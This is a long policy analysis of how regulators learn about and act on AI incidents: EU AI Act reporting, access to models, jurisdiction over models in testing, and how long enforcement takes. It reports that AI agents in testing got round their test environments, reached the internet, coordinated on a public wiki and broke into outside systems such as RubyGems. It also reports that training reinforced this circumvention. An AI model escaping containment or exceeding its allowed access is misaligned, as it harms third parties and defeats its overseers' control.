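The Next Web replied that OpenAI had signed a standard, the Code, but conceded that the wiki fitted none of its categories cleanly. That seems right, but the gap does not explain why OpenAI told nobody outside the company for weeks, since a company can report sooner or report more than the rules require. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Lawyers also dispute whether the reporting duties cover models still in testing.

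US rules left a similar gap. Fortune reported that no US law required OpenAI to disclose an incident like the one involving the wiki. California's SB 53 covers only "critical" safety incidents, which developers report to a state office.

Counting near misses as incidents would be one way to close the gap. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents as events that "did or could have caused harm". The wiki would qualify, because agents that can coordinate on a public website could use the same ability to do something worse.

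A broader definition would produce many reports. If each of 15 providers reported 80 incidents, about as many as OpenAI described to California's investigators, the AI Office's safety unit of about 40 people would receive 1,200. The office could ask for full reports within days when an incident harmed someone, and for a short monthly list of the rest. Even with only one line per incident, the office would have learned in June that agents were getting onto the internet, provided that the team that saw this had passed the news on.

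On 16 September, OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misalignment, along with several more cases, according to Euractiv. The response was quick, but the company wrote the framework itself and can change it.

### What each kind of access reveals

An authority can learn a good deal about what a model can do even if it can only send the model questions and read the answers. AISI measured Mythos Preview's hacking abilities by setting it tasks and seeing how far it got. Success at a task is strong evidence of an ability, but failure is weaker evidence that the ability is missing, because a better prompt or more computing time might have worked, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

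Access to a model's internals allows more rigorous tests. With the weights, testers can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests and then see what it can do. They can also examine the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI used records of such reasoning to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Staff searched the reasoning of models in training and found that attempts to get round the test environment's limits had become more common over time, and that training had reinforced them. Someone who tested only the finished model might have seen its bad behaviour without learning where it came from.

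But OpenAI had these records all along. Staff found the pattern after they used what they learned from the attack to improve their search methods. An outside authority with the same access in June might have missed it too.

Documents and conversations with staff reveal what a company noticed, what it decided and why. No test of a model could have shown that an OpenAI team had seen the warning signs in May. Documents can also expose weak reasoning, as METR found when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI have some access to documents and staff, on terms the companies agreed to.

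A tester with good access to a model is more useful than extensive documentation for finding a dangerous ability that nobody has looked for, but documents and staff are more useful for uncovering a known problem that a company has kept quiet. For example, ENISA could use its access to Mythos 5 to learn how well the model breaks into networks, but not what Anthropic's staff had seen it do.

### Whistleblowers and complaints

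Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a tool for whistleblowers, a complaint tool and a channel for firms that build on a model. These could raise the chance of discovery much more cheaply than inspections could.

Suppose 15 employees know about a hidden fault, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98^15, or about 26%, just above the one in four needed in the earlier example. If only three employees know, the chance falls to about 6%. These figures are invented, and employees do not decide independently, since a threat of dismissal may silence all of them at once. But the calculation shows why a company with something to hide would restrict who knows about it, and why protecting employees can do more than raising fines.

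Some AI company employees are willing to talk. Reuters based part of its account of the wiki on people familiar with events inside OpenAI. OpenAI also has an internal channel, and its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers AI safety and encourages staff to report early, even if they are unsure that anything is wrong. An internal channel can correct honest mistakes quickly, but it is less useful when the managers who receive the report want to keep the problem quiet. The weakness of an EU tool is that most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's employees work in the United States, where the AI Office can do little to protect them from retaliation.

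Complaints from victims could help too. RubyGems knew in May that somebody had attacked it. Many of the packages had "oai" in their names or contact details, which suggested a link to OpenAI, but nobody publicly made the connection for four months. If victims reported such attacks to the AI Office, it could ask the handful of companies with suitable agents to search their logs for the attacked site's address. The request would give a company that had not noticed the attack a reason to look, and any company that answered falsely would risk a fine.

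The outside researchers showed that detection can require few resources. A small group found the wiki by searching public websites, and some of the same people then traced the RubyGems attack. The AI Office could hire such a group or do the same work itself without access to the companies. This works only for agents that leave public traces, so it would miss a problem that stayed inside a company's network.

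### Public documentation

Publishing safety information lets researchers, journalists and customers check it, not just the regulator. But disclosure has been poor so far. Companies said little about how they kept their 2023 commitments to the White House, especially on protecting model weights, and leading developers have described their training data only in broad terms.

Even less information was available about incidents. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) looked for OpenAI's framework for reporting serious incidents and found no information. It noted that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had agreed to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, but it could not find out how they used the agreement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now has a section on critical safety incidents, which includes reporting them to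 outsiders. The RubyGems case shows that this did not guarantee better reporting.

Reviews of this kind check whether a company has published something, not whether it is true or complete. A company could score full marks for its incident policy without disclosing an important incident. Reports under the Code go to the AI Office and national authorities, not to the public, so outsiders cannot check them either. The Commission declined to say when it received OpenAI's report on the wiki, so outsiders could not judge whether the company had sent it "without undue delay". The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* rightly calls timing the whole question. The Commission could publish the date of each report and a one-sentence description without giving attackers useful information.

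### Compulsory access

Authorities can learn more when they have the power to demand documents. The AI Office made formal requests when voluntary documents were insufficient. OpenAI disclosed roughly three times as many incidents to California's investigators as it had made public.

Compelling developers to disclose information works best when officials know what to ask for. A request for "serious incidents" might not have covered the wiki, because OpenAI could honestly say that it did not consider the wiki serious, whereas a request for "all incidents in which a model reached the internet without permission" probably would have. Officials can write better requests after each incident, and whistleblowers can tell them which questions to add.

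Compulsory access also can't produce information the company never had. The leaders of OpenAI's security response in early July could have answered every question truthfully without mentioning the agents' messages, because they did not know about or understand them. An authority would have had to ask the right team or read the records itself. Requiring companies to keep searchable logs and pass warnings to the people in charge may therefore be more useful than raising fines again.

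### What would settle the question

The AI Office could test whether providers report what they know. It could use Article 91 to demand a provider's full internal list of incidents for, say, the last six months of 2026, and compare it with the reports the provider had filed. If the provider had reported nearly all the incidents that met the definition, that would be good evidence that the reporting duty works. If many were missing, the office could count them and ask the provider why it had not reported them.

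Such a comparison would miss incidents that the company left off its list or never noticed. Outside discoveries can help estimate how many. Suppose researchers independently find ten incidents involving one company's agents, and the company had already reported five of them. If the ten are typical, the company reports about half of its incidents, so 20 reports in total would imply about 40 incidents. This estimate would probably be too low, since incidents that outsiders can see are also easier for the company to notice. OpenAI's three known cases in 2026, one of them disputed, are too few for this calculation. The numbers would become useful if the AI Office paid for regular searches and published how many of the incidents it found had already been reported.

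Access to models needs to be assessed separately. The EU should be able to show how many days pass between its request for a new model and its first independent test, which versions its testers can use, and whether they find anything the developer's documents left out. ENISA's work on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra could provide the first results.

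## Which authority has jurisdiction over a model?

An authority's power to demand documents or run tests is useful only if it has jurisdiction over the model, and it is often unclear whether it does. A model may still be in testing when it causes harm, its developer may be on another continent, and several authorities may each be responsible for part of the same chatbot. Most countries also have no leading developer on their territory to inspect or license.

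The dispute over testing is the most urgent, because the European Commission is considering formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that broke out of tests. On 18 September 2026, Google disclosed a similar accident, in which a Gemini model used online information and guessed logins to get into three companies' systems while Google was testing the model's cybersecurity skills (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

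### Models still in testing

The AI Act borrows its structure from product safety law, and most of its duties begin when a company places a model on the market. A company does this when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge.

Two provisions suggest that the Act does not cover tests run before release. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market or a system into service. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for such work before release. On this reading, a developer that loses control of an unreleased model during a test has not broken the Act, however much damage the model does. Constantin reports that lawyers made this argument about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents in October.

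The European Commission told Soares that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model". In its view, the lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, in which a model learns its general abilities from a great deal of data. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) base this on recitals 114 and 115, explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act that mention the whole lifecycle. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but not to override them, so Article 2(8) is a serious obstacle to this view.

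Article 52 gives the Commission a better argument, because the duty to notify it of a large model can apply before training ends. Legislators probably would not have included this duty if they wanted the Act to ignore unreleased models. But a duty to report a training run is much narrower than a duty to keep the model contained.

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act does not apply to training and testing as such, but does apply once a company deploys a model, even if only its own staff use it. The Act counts supplying an AI system "for own use" as putting it into service. Recital 97 adds that a model counts as being on the market once its provider has built it into such a system. Developers usually have to build a model into a system before their staff can use it for real work, because the model needs tools and permissions.

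Apollo Research accepts one exception, for models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. It compares this with EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as laboratory-scale work not aimed at developing a product. A model built only to study how models work could qualify, but not one that helps engineers build the company's next commercial model.

The three readings lead to different results:

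| Situation | Commission | Apollo Research | Lawyers who rely on the testing exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model in testing that nobody yet uses for work | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| An unreleased model that staff use to write the company's software | Covered | Covered, if the use has a link to the EU | Probably not covered |
| A new test of a model already on sale in the EU | Covered | Covered | Covered |

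The tests behind the Hugging Face attack involved more than one model, and OpenAI was not yet selling one of them. If another was already on sale in the EU, the exemption no longer applied to it. The guidelines also treat everything a provider develops from one pre-training run as the same model. If a company started selling a model in March, trained it further in June and lost control of the new version in July, the Commission could argue that the model had been on the market since March. This is probably its safest argument, although the guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

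Article 2(8) also says that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a simulated environment. OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, which seems to help the Commission, but an accidental escape fits the definition poorly because OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside a simulated environment.

The Commission may try to avoid the question of jurisdiction. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A case on that basis would concern the company's decisions before the test more than the test itself. In product liability, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, raises the related question of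 whether an AI company need only say it did not want an accident, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one. Examining the precautions makes more sense, because the developer designs both the test and the barriers around it.

Even if the Act applies, a recall achieves little against a model that nobody can buy. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can say it has shut the model down and now uses a different one. He suggests checking whether companies keep their promises under the Code of Practice, and says regulators could restrict a model's internet access until the provider has fixed the safety problem. That restriction would directly address the kind of accident that happened in 2026.

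### Models that never leave the company

Some models may never be released outside a company. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper explain why regulators struggle to establish jurisdiction over such models. A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls under the law before it demands information, checks compliance and punishes breaches. With an internal model, it needs facts from the company to establish that the law applies, but cannot demand those facts until it has done so.

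The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights from developers. But officials would have to know which companies to ask, and the bill's main sanction is a ban on releasing models that do not comply. A company could breach its duty to cooperate and use a powerful model internally for years, and nobody would find out unless an employee spoke up or the company eventually released it.

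The Commission is in a better position with OpenAI and Anthropic, because they already sell models in the EU and it knows where to send its questions. It has the most difficulty with a developer that has no EU product. The AI Office also receives less information about models that a company only uses internally. Under the Code, a provider must give the AI Office a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results when it places the model on the market. For an internal model, the AI Office mainly gets a general description of the company's safety procedures, plus reports of serious incidents.

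Laws in California and New York explicitly cover internal use. Every quarter, large developers must send officials a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. They must also review their risk assessments before they use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. A developer could gradually move a model from an experiment to daily work without ever deciding that its use had become extensive.

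New York requires large developers to register with the Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew the registration every two years. Officials will therefore know which companies to question, but not which models each company runs. The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

### Developers and models abroad

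According to the European Commission, the EU's rules apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The EU cannot send inspectors into a provider's San Francisco office without its consent, but it can fine the provider and restrict its sales. Both threats are effective only if the provider wants European customers.

A company that withholds a model from the EU escapes most of this, although the model may still affect Europe. If a developer offers a model with strong hacking abilities only in the United States, and a criminal there uses it to break into a hospital in Lyon, the AI Office cannot recall the model because it was never on sale in the EU. Article 2(1)(c) of the Act does cover foreign providers of AI systems whose output people use in the EU. *Regulating AI Agents* interprets this as covering general-purpose models too, but the article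 mentions only systems. It is also doubtful that a hospital "uses" the output of a program that attacks it.

Strict rules could widen this gap if companies respond by withholding their best models from Europe. European hospitals would then face attackers who had a model that the hospitals could not use to defend themselves, and the AI Office would have less information about that model.

EU rules may also influence models sold elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports Christoph's argument that this influence will be weaker than it was with the GDPR. Companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with the GDPR and had little reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full documentation. Others reply that the Code's safety measures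 apply to the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market would cost too much. Both arguments can be right, because a company can easily limit documentation to Europe, but training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons changes it for every customer unless the company maintains a second version.

Open-weight models are even harder to supervise. The guidelines count a direct download as a way of placing a model on the market, so a Chinese company that offers its weights to European users can be a provider under the Act. But if the company has no office, staff or revenue in Europe, the AI Office has little to seize or restrict. The problem grows when someone removes the safeguards and uploads the altered copy anonymously. A person who does this outside any commercial activity may not count as a provider.

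Authorities can still act against the people and firms they can find, for example by inspecting a European company that builds a product on the altered model, or by prosecuting someone who uses it to commit a crime. This works reasonably well for a biased hiring tool, because the employer is easy to identify. It works poorly against a single attacker with a downloaded model, because the authority would probably learn of the case only after the attack.

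### Several authorities for one chatbot

Inside the EU, too many authorities often have a claim to jurisdiction. Grok, for example, is available both inside X and as a separate service. The AI Office supervises the underlying model, data protection authorities can act if the chatbot misuses personal data, and X has duties under the Digital Services Act as a very large online platform. Some authority also has to apply the AI Act's rules on AI systems to the chatbot itself.

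The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extends the AI Office's authority over AI systems. The Office now has exclusive power over a system built on a general-purpose model if both come from the same corporate group, even if different companies in the group make them. A group therefore cannot change its supervisor by having one subsidiary train the model and another sell a chatbot built on it.

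| What needs supervising | Responsible authority |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A chatbot from the same group as its model | AI Office, except in certain cases such as sectors with their own supervisor |
| A chatbot that another firm builds on the model | National market surveillance authority |
| A chatbot inside a very large platform or search engine | The Commission, starting from the platform's risk assessment and audit under the Digital Services Act |
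| A hospital's or bank's use of a chatbot | National authority |
| An EU institution's use of a chatbot | European Data Protection Supervisor |
| Personal data in any of these cases | Usually a national data protection authority |

The division is clearer than before, but it creates new delays. A national authority that receives complaints about a chatbot the AI Office supervises has to ask the Office to act. The Office then has up to four months to agree or explain why it won't, so people may wait that long to learn whether anyone will open a case.

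Sharing information is also difficult. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, officials may use what they learn under the Digital Services Act in an AI Act case, or vice versa, only if the company agrees, and a company under investigation has reason to refuse. The authorities must also take account of one another's fines, so that a company does not pay excessively for the same conduct.

EU governments had until 2 August 2025 to name their national authorities, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*. Several missed the deadline. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council listed the delay in setting up these authorities among the reasons the AI Act had burdened companies more than expected. The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, so the late governments have some time to catch up.

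*Regulating AI Agents* finds that AI agents blur the division of responsibilities between the AI Office and the national authorities and may delay action. Most agents count as AI systems, though not necessarily high-risk ones, and many also rely on a general-purpose model. The AI Act assumes that officials can tell a model from a system and a provider from a deployer, and that the risks of each stay fairly stable after release. All of these assumptions are less reliable when an agent chooses its own tools and adapts its plans.

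Anthropic tested an AI agent that ran a vending machine. After improvements, the agent did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. If a newspaper in Madrid used such an agent, a Spanish authority would supervise the newspaper and the AI Office would supervise the model. The AI Office would also supervise the agent if Anthropic had built it. The Spanish officials would see the losses first, but only the AI Office could examine why the model behaved differently in another setting.

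### Washington and the states

American developers face a similar conflict between the federal government and the states. A valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. Congress can therefore stop states from regulating AI, but attempts so far have met strong resistance. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

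In December 2025, President Trump tried to limit state AI laws without Congress by signing an executive order. It directed the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the Department of Commerce to list the ones it considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and California's SB 53 took effect a few weeks later.

The dispute is now about what Congress would offer in exchange for overriding state laws. In the 2026 Senate draft, developers would owe a duty of care and the federal government could block unsafe models. Supporters of a single federal law argue that a developer cannot sensibly train one model for California and another for New York. Opponents answer that the states have passed binding rules for frontier developers while Congress has not, and that an override could replace those rules with promises such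 as the White House Accord.

The effect of an override would depend heavily on its wording. If it covered only laws written for AI, it would remove SB 53 but probably leave California's lawsuit against OpenAI intact, because that suit is based on the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. If it also barred states from using general laws against developers, it would end the cases that have so far extracted the most information from OpenAI.

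The case for one national rule on the models themselves is strong, for the same reason that the EU gave one office the task of supervising them. But it does not justify overriding state laws without imposing federal duties in their place, or stopping states from protecting patients, tenants and consumers when local businesses use AI.

### Countries without a leading developer

Outside the United States and China, most governments have to supervise models that foreign companies build. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* examined what such governments have done. It covers jurisdictions, including the EU, that matter as markets or rule-makers but host no developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models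 there, though outside estimates put their compute below the threshold.

The researchers read laws, official guidance, strategies and draft rules, and recorded each relevant provision separately. They looked at four subjects: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, banning certain practices and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. When they confirmed that a jurisdiction had no provision on a subject, they recorded that too. Local experts helped check the results, which are current as of 30 July 2026.

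Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions on at least three of the four subjects, and eleven have something on all four. Only five have more than one provision on every subject. Most of the provisions have little force:

- Only 22% are in binding law.
- Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI.
- Four in five of the responsible bodies received their mandates before general-purpose AI became a concern.
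- Bans address what people do with a system almost four times as often as what the system is able to do.

Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions requires developers to evaluate their models. Almost all the bodies that evaluate models lack the power to act on what they find.

These figures count provisions without measuring how well they work. A country with one strict, well-enforced law could look weaker than one with ten vague strategies. But a missing duty on developers is easy to verify, and it is the more important result. Most of these governments could act only after a business or user caused harm, and only against that business or user.

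The writer Anton Leicht argues that such countries cannot realistically constrain American developers and should concentrate on how people use the models. That is sensible advice for hiring tools or medical software. It works less well for a model that can produce sexual images of children. Users may produce the images in any country, and punishing them one by one does not change what the model can do. Only the developer can remove that ability, through its choice of training data and safeguards.

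### What governments could change

Governments could make duties begin with development instead of release. The EU's notification duty already works this way, and the AI Act could add a duty to contain the model from the start of the large pre-training run. A compute threshold would keep most university research out of scope. For developers within the EU's reach, these earlier duties would largely end the dispute over testing. They would not cover a developer that trains its models abroad and sells nothing in Europe.

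Requiring foreign providers to appoint a local representative gives officials a contact for their questions who must also keep the documents. However, the representative cannot change the model, and a company that stays out of the market does not have to appoint one.

Mutual recognition would let one authority rely on another's tests. The EU and the United States already do this with inspections of medicine factories. For AI, a country with few experts could refuse to buy a model for its public services unless an institute such as Britain's AISI had tested it for certain dangers. The country would gain some influence over the developer without building its own laboratory. Full mutual recognition is a long way off, because both sides would have to impose comparable duties on developers, and most countries impose none.

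The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links the government testing institutes, could take a first step by agreeing on common tests, but it has no power over companies or its own members. When the White House asked companies in September 2026 to keep new models from Britain's AISI, Britain's membership in the network did not secure access.

A global framework could in principle cover models that a company withholds from a region, and give smaller countries a say. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop one within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). The countries that host the leading developers would have to accept that oversight, and the US government has resisted even binding domestic rules. *Mapping General-Purpose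 AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* cites Chatham House researchers who think meaningful coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border crisis.

According to the mapping study, governments can close many domestic gaps before they agree internationally on which abilities to ban. A country could, for example, give its existing evaluation body the power to demand changes before a public authority buys a model. This is less ambitious than a treaty, but the country can do it without other governments' agreement.

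### A ruling on testing

Only the Court of Justice of the EU can make the final decision on whether the AI Act covers models in testing. The most useful case would involve a model that its developer had never sold or used for internal work. If the Court upheld a fine for poor containment of such a model, the Commission's reading would prevail. If it annulled the fine because of Article 2(8), legislators would have to change the Act to cover similar accidents.

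The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic may not answer this question. If the Commission relies on models already on the market, the Court could decide the cases without ruling on unreleased ones. Either company could also settle by making binding promises, and then no court would need to interpret the exemption. A developer could provide a simpler test by refusing to answer questions about an unreleased model and challenging the fine for refusing. The Court would then have to decide how far the Commission's powers reach without first establishing the cause of a complicated accident.

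A final judgment could take years, but legislators may be faster. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it became law the following July. If the Commission proposed a similar amendment to Article 2(8), it would be admitting that the present text is not entirely clear, but developers would know much sooner whether they have a legal duty to contain the models they test.

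## Can supervision keep pace with new releases?

An AI Act investigation usually starts from one model, and by the time it ends the company may be selling another. For example, Claude Mythos 5 was one of three Anthropic models that broke into outside organisations during tests, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic had already released its successor, Mythos 5.1, by the time the Commission sent the company formal questions about the incidents in October 2026.

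Even a late fine costs the company money, but a late recall protects few people because most customers have already moved to the next model, which may have the same fault.

### The dilemma of control and the pacing problem

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, a government can easily change its course but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are clear, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that by then people and institutions have adjusted to the technology, and those with an interest in keeping it resist controls.

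The "pacing problem" is the claim that law fails to keep up with technology. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) presents evidence that technology is speeding up while legislatures, agencies and courts have slowed down. In one of its examples, the US Congress tied its clean-air requirements to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for a new one, even though the same law required the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically.

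The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma call for different remedies, although *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018) treats them as nearly the same. An authority that acted faster would solve the pacing problem, but it still would not know in advance which model will start attacking websites. Collingridge recommended keeping several options open and choosing technologies whose mistakes people can correct.

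Closed models are easier to correct than his dilemma suggests. A provider can change or switch off such a model for everyone within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Most of the disruption then falls on customers who depend on the model, and there is less of it if they can switch to another supplier. The dilemma applies in full to open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies.

### Two years to fine X

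The European Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act gives an idea of how long enforcement takes. The Commission opened its case against the social network X on 18 December 2023, having already studied X's risk assessment, transparency report and answers to a formal request for information, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Commission opens formal probe into X* (2023). It fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, 718 days after opening the case. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three breaches: a paid "blue checkmark" that misled users, an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and obstacles for researchers seeking data.

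OpenAI released five flagship models while the case was open:

| Period | Case against X | New OpenAI flagship models |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to July 2024 | From the opening to the preliminary findings | GPT-4o (May 2024) |
| July 2024 to December 2025 | From the preliminary findings to the decision | o1 (September 2024), GPT-4.5 (February 2025), o3 (April 2025), GPT-5 (August 2025) |

After the decision, X had 90 working days, until about mid-April 2026, to submit a plan for fixing the archive and researchers' access. Another part of the investigation, into illegal content and the manipulation of information, was still under way in January 2026.

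Anthropic replaced its models even faster in 2026. It announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, had released Mythos 5 by 12 June and released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. That is two replacements in 147 days. At that pace, there would be about ten during a case as long as the one against X. Two intervals are a weak basis for a forecast, and a new version number can mark a small change. A case about one version may also cover the next if both come from the same pre-training run.

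So far the AI Office has moved about as fast as the Commission did with X. The Commission opened that case within four months of the law taking effect for the largest platforms, and the AI Office may open its first cases four or five months after getting its powers. If those cases take as long as the one against X, the decisions will come around the end of 2028, about two and a half years after the incidents.

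The Commission is responsible for only part of such a delay. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper about robots and other AI with a physical body, proposes measuring how long reporting takes separately from how long institutions take to respond. In the Hugging Face case, about eight weeks passed between the first warning signs inside OpenAI and the company's public disclosure. Another twelve weeks passed before the Commission's formal request in October, the only period the Commission could have shortened by acting faster.

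### What takes the time

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for cases against model providers. The Commission can gather evidence before it opens proceedings, by requesting information or evaluating a model. It needs to do this because it cannot accuse a company of skipping a test without finding out which tests the company ran.

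Before the Commission can fine a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to answer the accusations in writing, and it can ask for more time. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting evidence in annexes. In it, the company can try to show that officials have misread a test result or blamed the wrong company.

To reply properly, the company also needs to see the evidence. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a right of access to their own file, but the file may contain other companies' secrets. Suppose a small firm complained about OpenAI and sent the Commission its own product plans. OpenAI would get the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with the secrets blacked out. Normally, only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom OpenAI had named in advance could read the whole file, and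 they could not pass the secrets on to OpenAI. Officials may have to check claims of secrecy document by document and give the owner of the information at least a week to object to disclosure.

These waiting periods add up to only weeks, so most of the 718 days in the case against X must have gone on investigating, analysing and writing. The decision runs to 181 pages, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026). For each breach, it sets out the preliminary findings, X's defence and the Commission's assessment of that defence, as Tech Policy Press' *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe's €120 Million X Decision* describes. More staff could speed up much of this work without reducing the company's rights.

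The Commission has to be thorough because a court may review its decision. X, its parent companies and Elon Musk filed three appeals on 16 February 2026 (heise online, *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*). In one, the applicants argue that the Commission read the duty to give researchers data too broadly, did not give adequate reasons for the fine and ignored the novelty of the alleged infringement (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-120/26*, 2026). Companies will probably raise the same objections to the first AI Act fines, since every infringement will be new.

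### Time limits for fines

The Commission has five years from a breach to fine a model provider. If the breach continues, the five years start when it stops. The five-year period restarts each time the Commission requests information or access to a model, invites the provider to a structured dialogue or opens proceedings, up to a limit of ten years. Time spent in court does not count.

If a provider broke the Act in July 2026, the Commission would have until July 2031 to fine it. A request for information in October 2026 would extend the deadline to October 2031, and further steps could extend it to July 2036 at the latest, plus any time in court. A company therefore cannot escape a fine by replacing the model, but the deadline puts little pressure on officials to finish quickly.

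These rules for models have applied since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. On 12 October the Commission published similar draft rules for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, such as chatbots from the same group as their model. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that, under the draft, six kinds of investigative step would restart the five-year clock, again up to a maximum of ten years, and companies would see the full evidence only through outside advisers. The consultation closed on 9 November. The Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year but does not appear to have done so by early December.

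### Faster tools and their costs

The Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is initial evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It can then keep the model off the market while it investigates. Errors are more likely under this procedure because officials decide before they have heard the full defence. The US order against Anthropic in June 2026 shows how disruptive a hasty order can be.

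Binding commitments under Article 93 are also quick, though they leave open whether the company broke the law. On the day it fined X, the Commission announced that TikTok had made legally binding promises about advertising transparency (Brandstätter and Newman, 2025, *X fined €120m for breach of EU's Digital Services Act*). If an AI provider breaks its promises or the risks of its model change significantly, the Commission can reopen the case.

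Duties on a company's procedures address the replacement of models most directly. The decision against X was still useful after two years because X still had the checkmark, the archive and the obstacles for researchers. An AI developer's procedures for isolating tests, keeping logs or assessing risk may last just as long, even if its models change every few months. An order to improve those procedures would apply to whatever model the company was testing by then. The possible case over risk assessment that Stanciuc describes would concern such procedures.

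The Digital Services Act already requires a risk assessment before each major new feature. In January 2026 the Commission opened a second investigation into X, over the chatbot Grok. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, the Commission is examining, among other things, whether X carried out an assessment before it introduced Grok features that significantly changed the platform's risks. It could examine this without a new rule for Grok. But a company can complete every required assessment and still release a dangerous model.

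Rules that officials can update would avoid the mistake in the ozone law. The Commission can already amend the criteria for models with systemic risk without a new act of Parliament. A law could go further and adjust some duties automatically when a measurement passes a set level, an approach called "trigger-based adjustment" in the paper on embodied AI. For example, stricter security rules could apply once a model completes a simulated attack on a company network. But developers plan training runs months ahead, and a change could impose new costs after they have committed money. Companies might also train a model to stay just below the level.

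Codes of practice are easier to revise than statutes. The EU could add a category for cases such as the German wiki, where agents misbehaved without causing serious harm. But a company can refuse to sign a code, as Meta did, and a code cannot create duties that the AI Act does not support.

Continuous dialogue is even faster, because officials can ask about a new model before its release. But it leaves the company more control over what officials learn, and the public may never find out what the two sides agreed.

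*The Moral Check* (2026) proposes automated checks that run as often as developers deploy new software. Before every test, for example, a program could confirm that the test environment has no internet connection. Such checks would be cheap and nearly immediate, but they work only for rules that can be written in code. No program can yet judge whether a company's risk assessment was reasonable.

### The case for going slowly

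Some delay protects companies and the public from mistakes. For example, a court annulled the Garante's fine against OpenAI because the case should have moved to Ireland. A wrong order against a widely used model could do more damage, since hospitals and other customers might lose a tool they could not quickly replace.

Rules written early can also preserve a bad standard. If California's SB 1047 had become law, companies would have spent money complying with a compute threshold that probably missed capable models such as o1-mini. In the introduction to Marchant and colleagues' book, Andrew Askland considers the objection that rules that soon become obsolete may hold back a technology. He replies that if lawmakers wait, the technology may become so bound up with other systems that they can no longer change how it develops.

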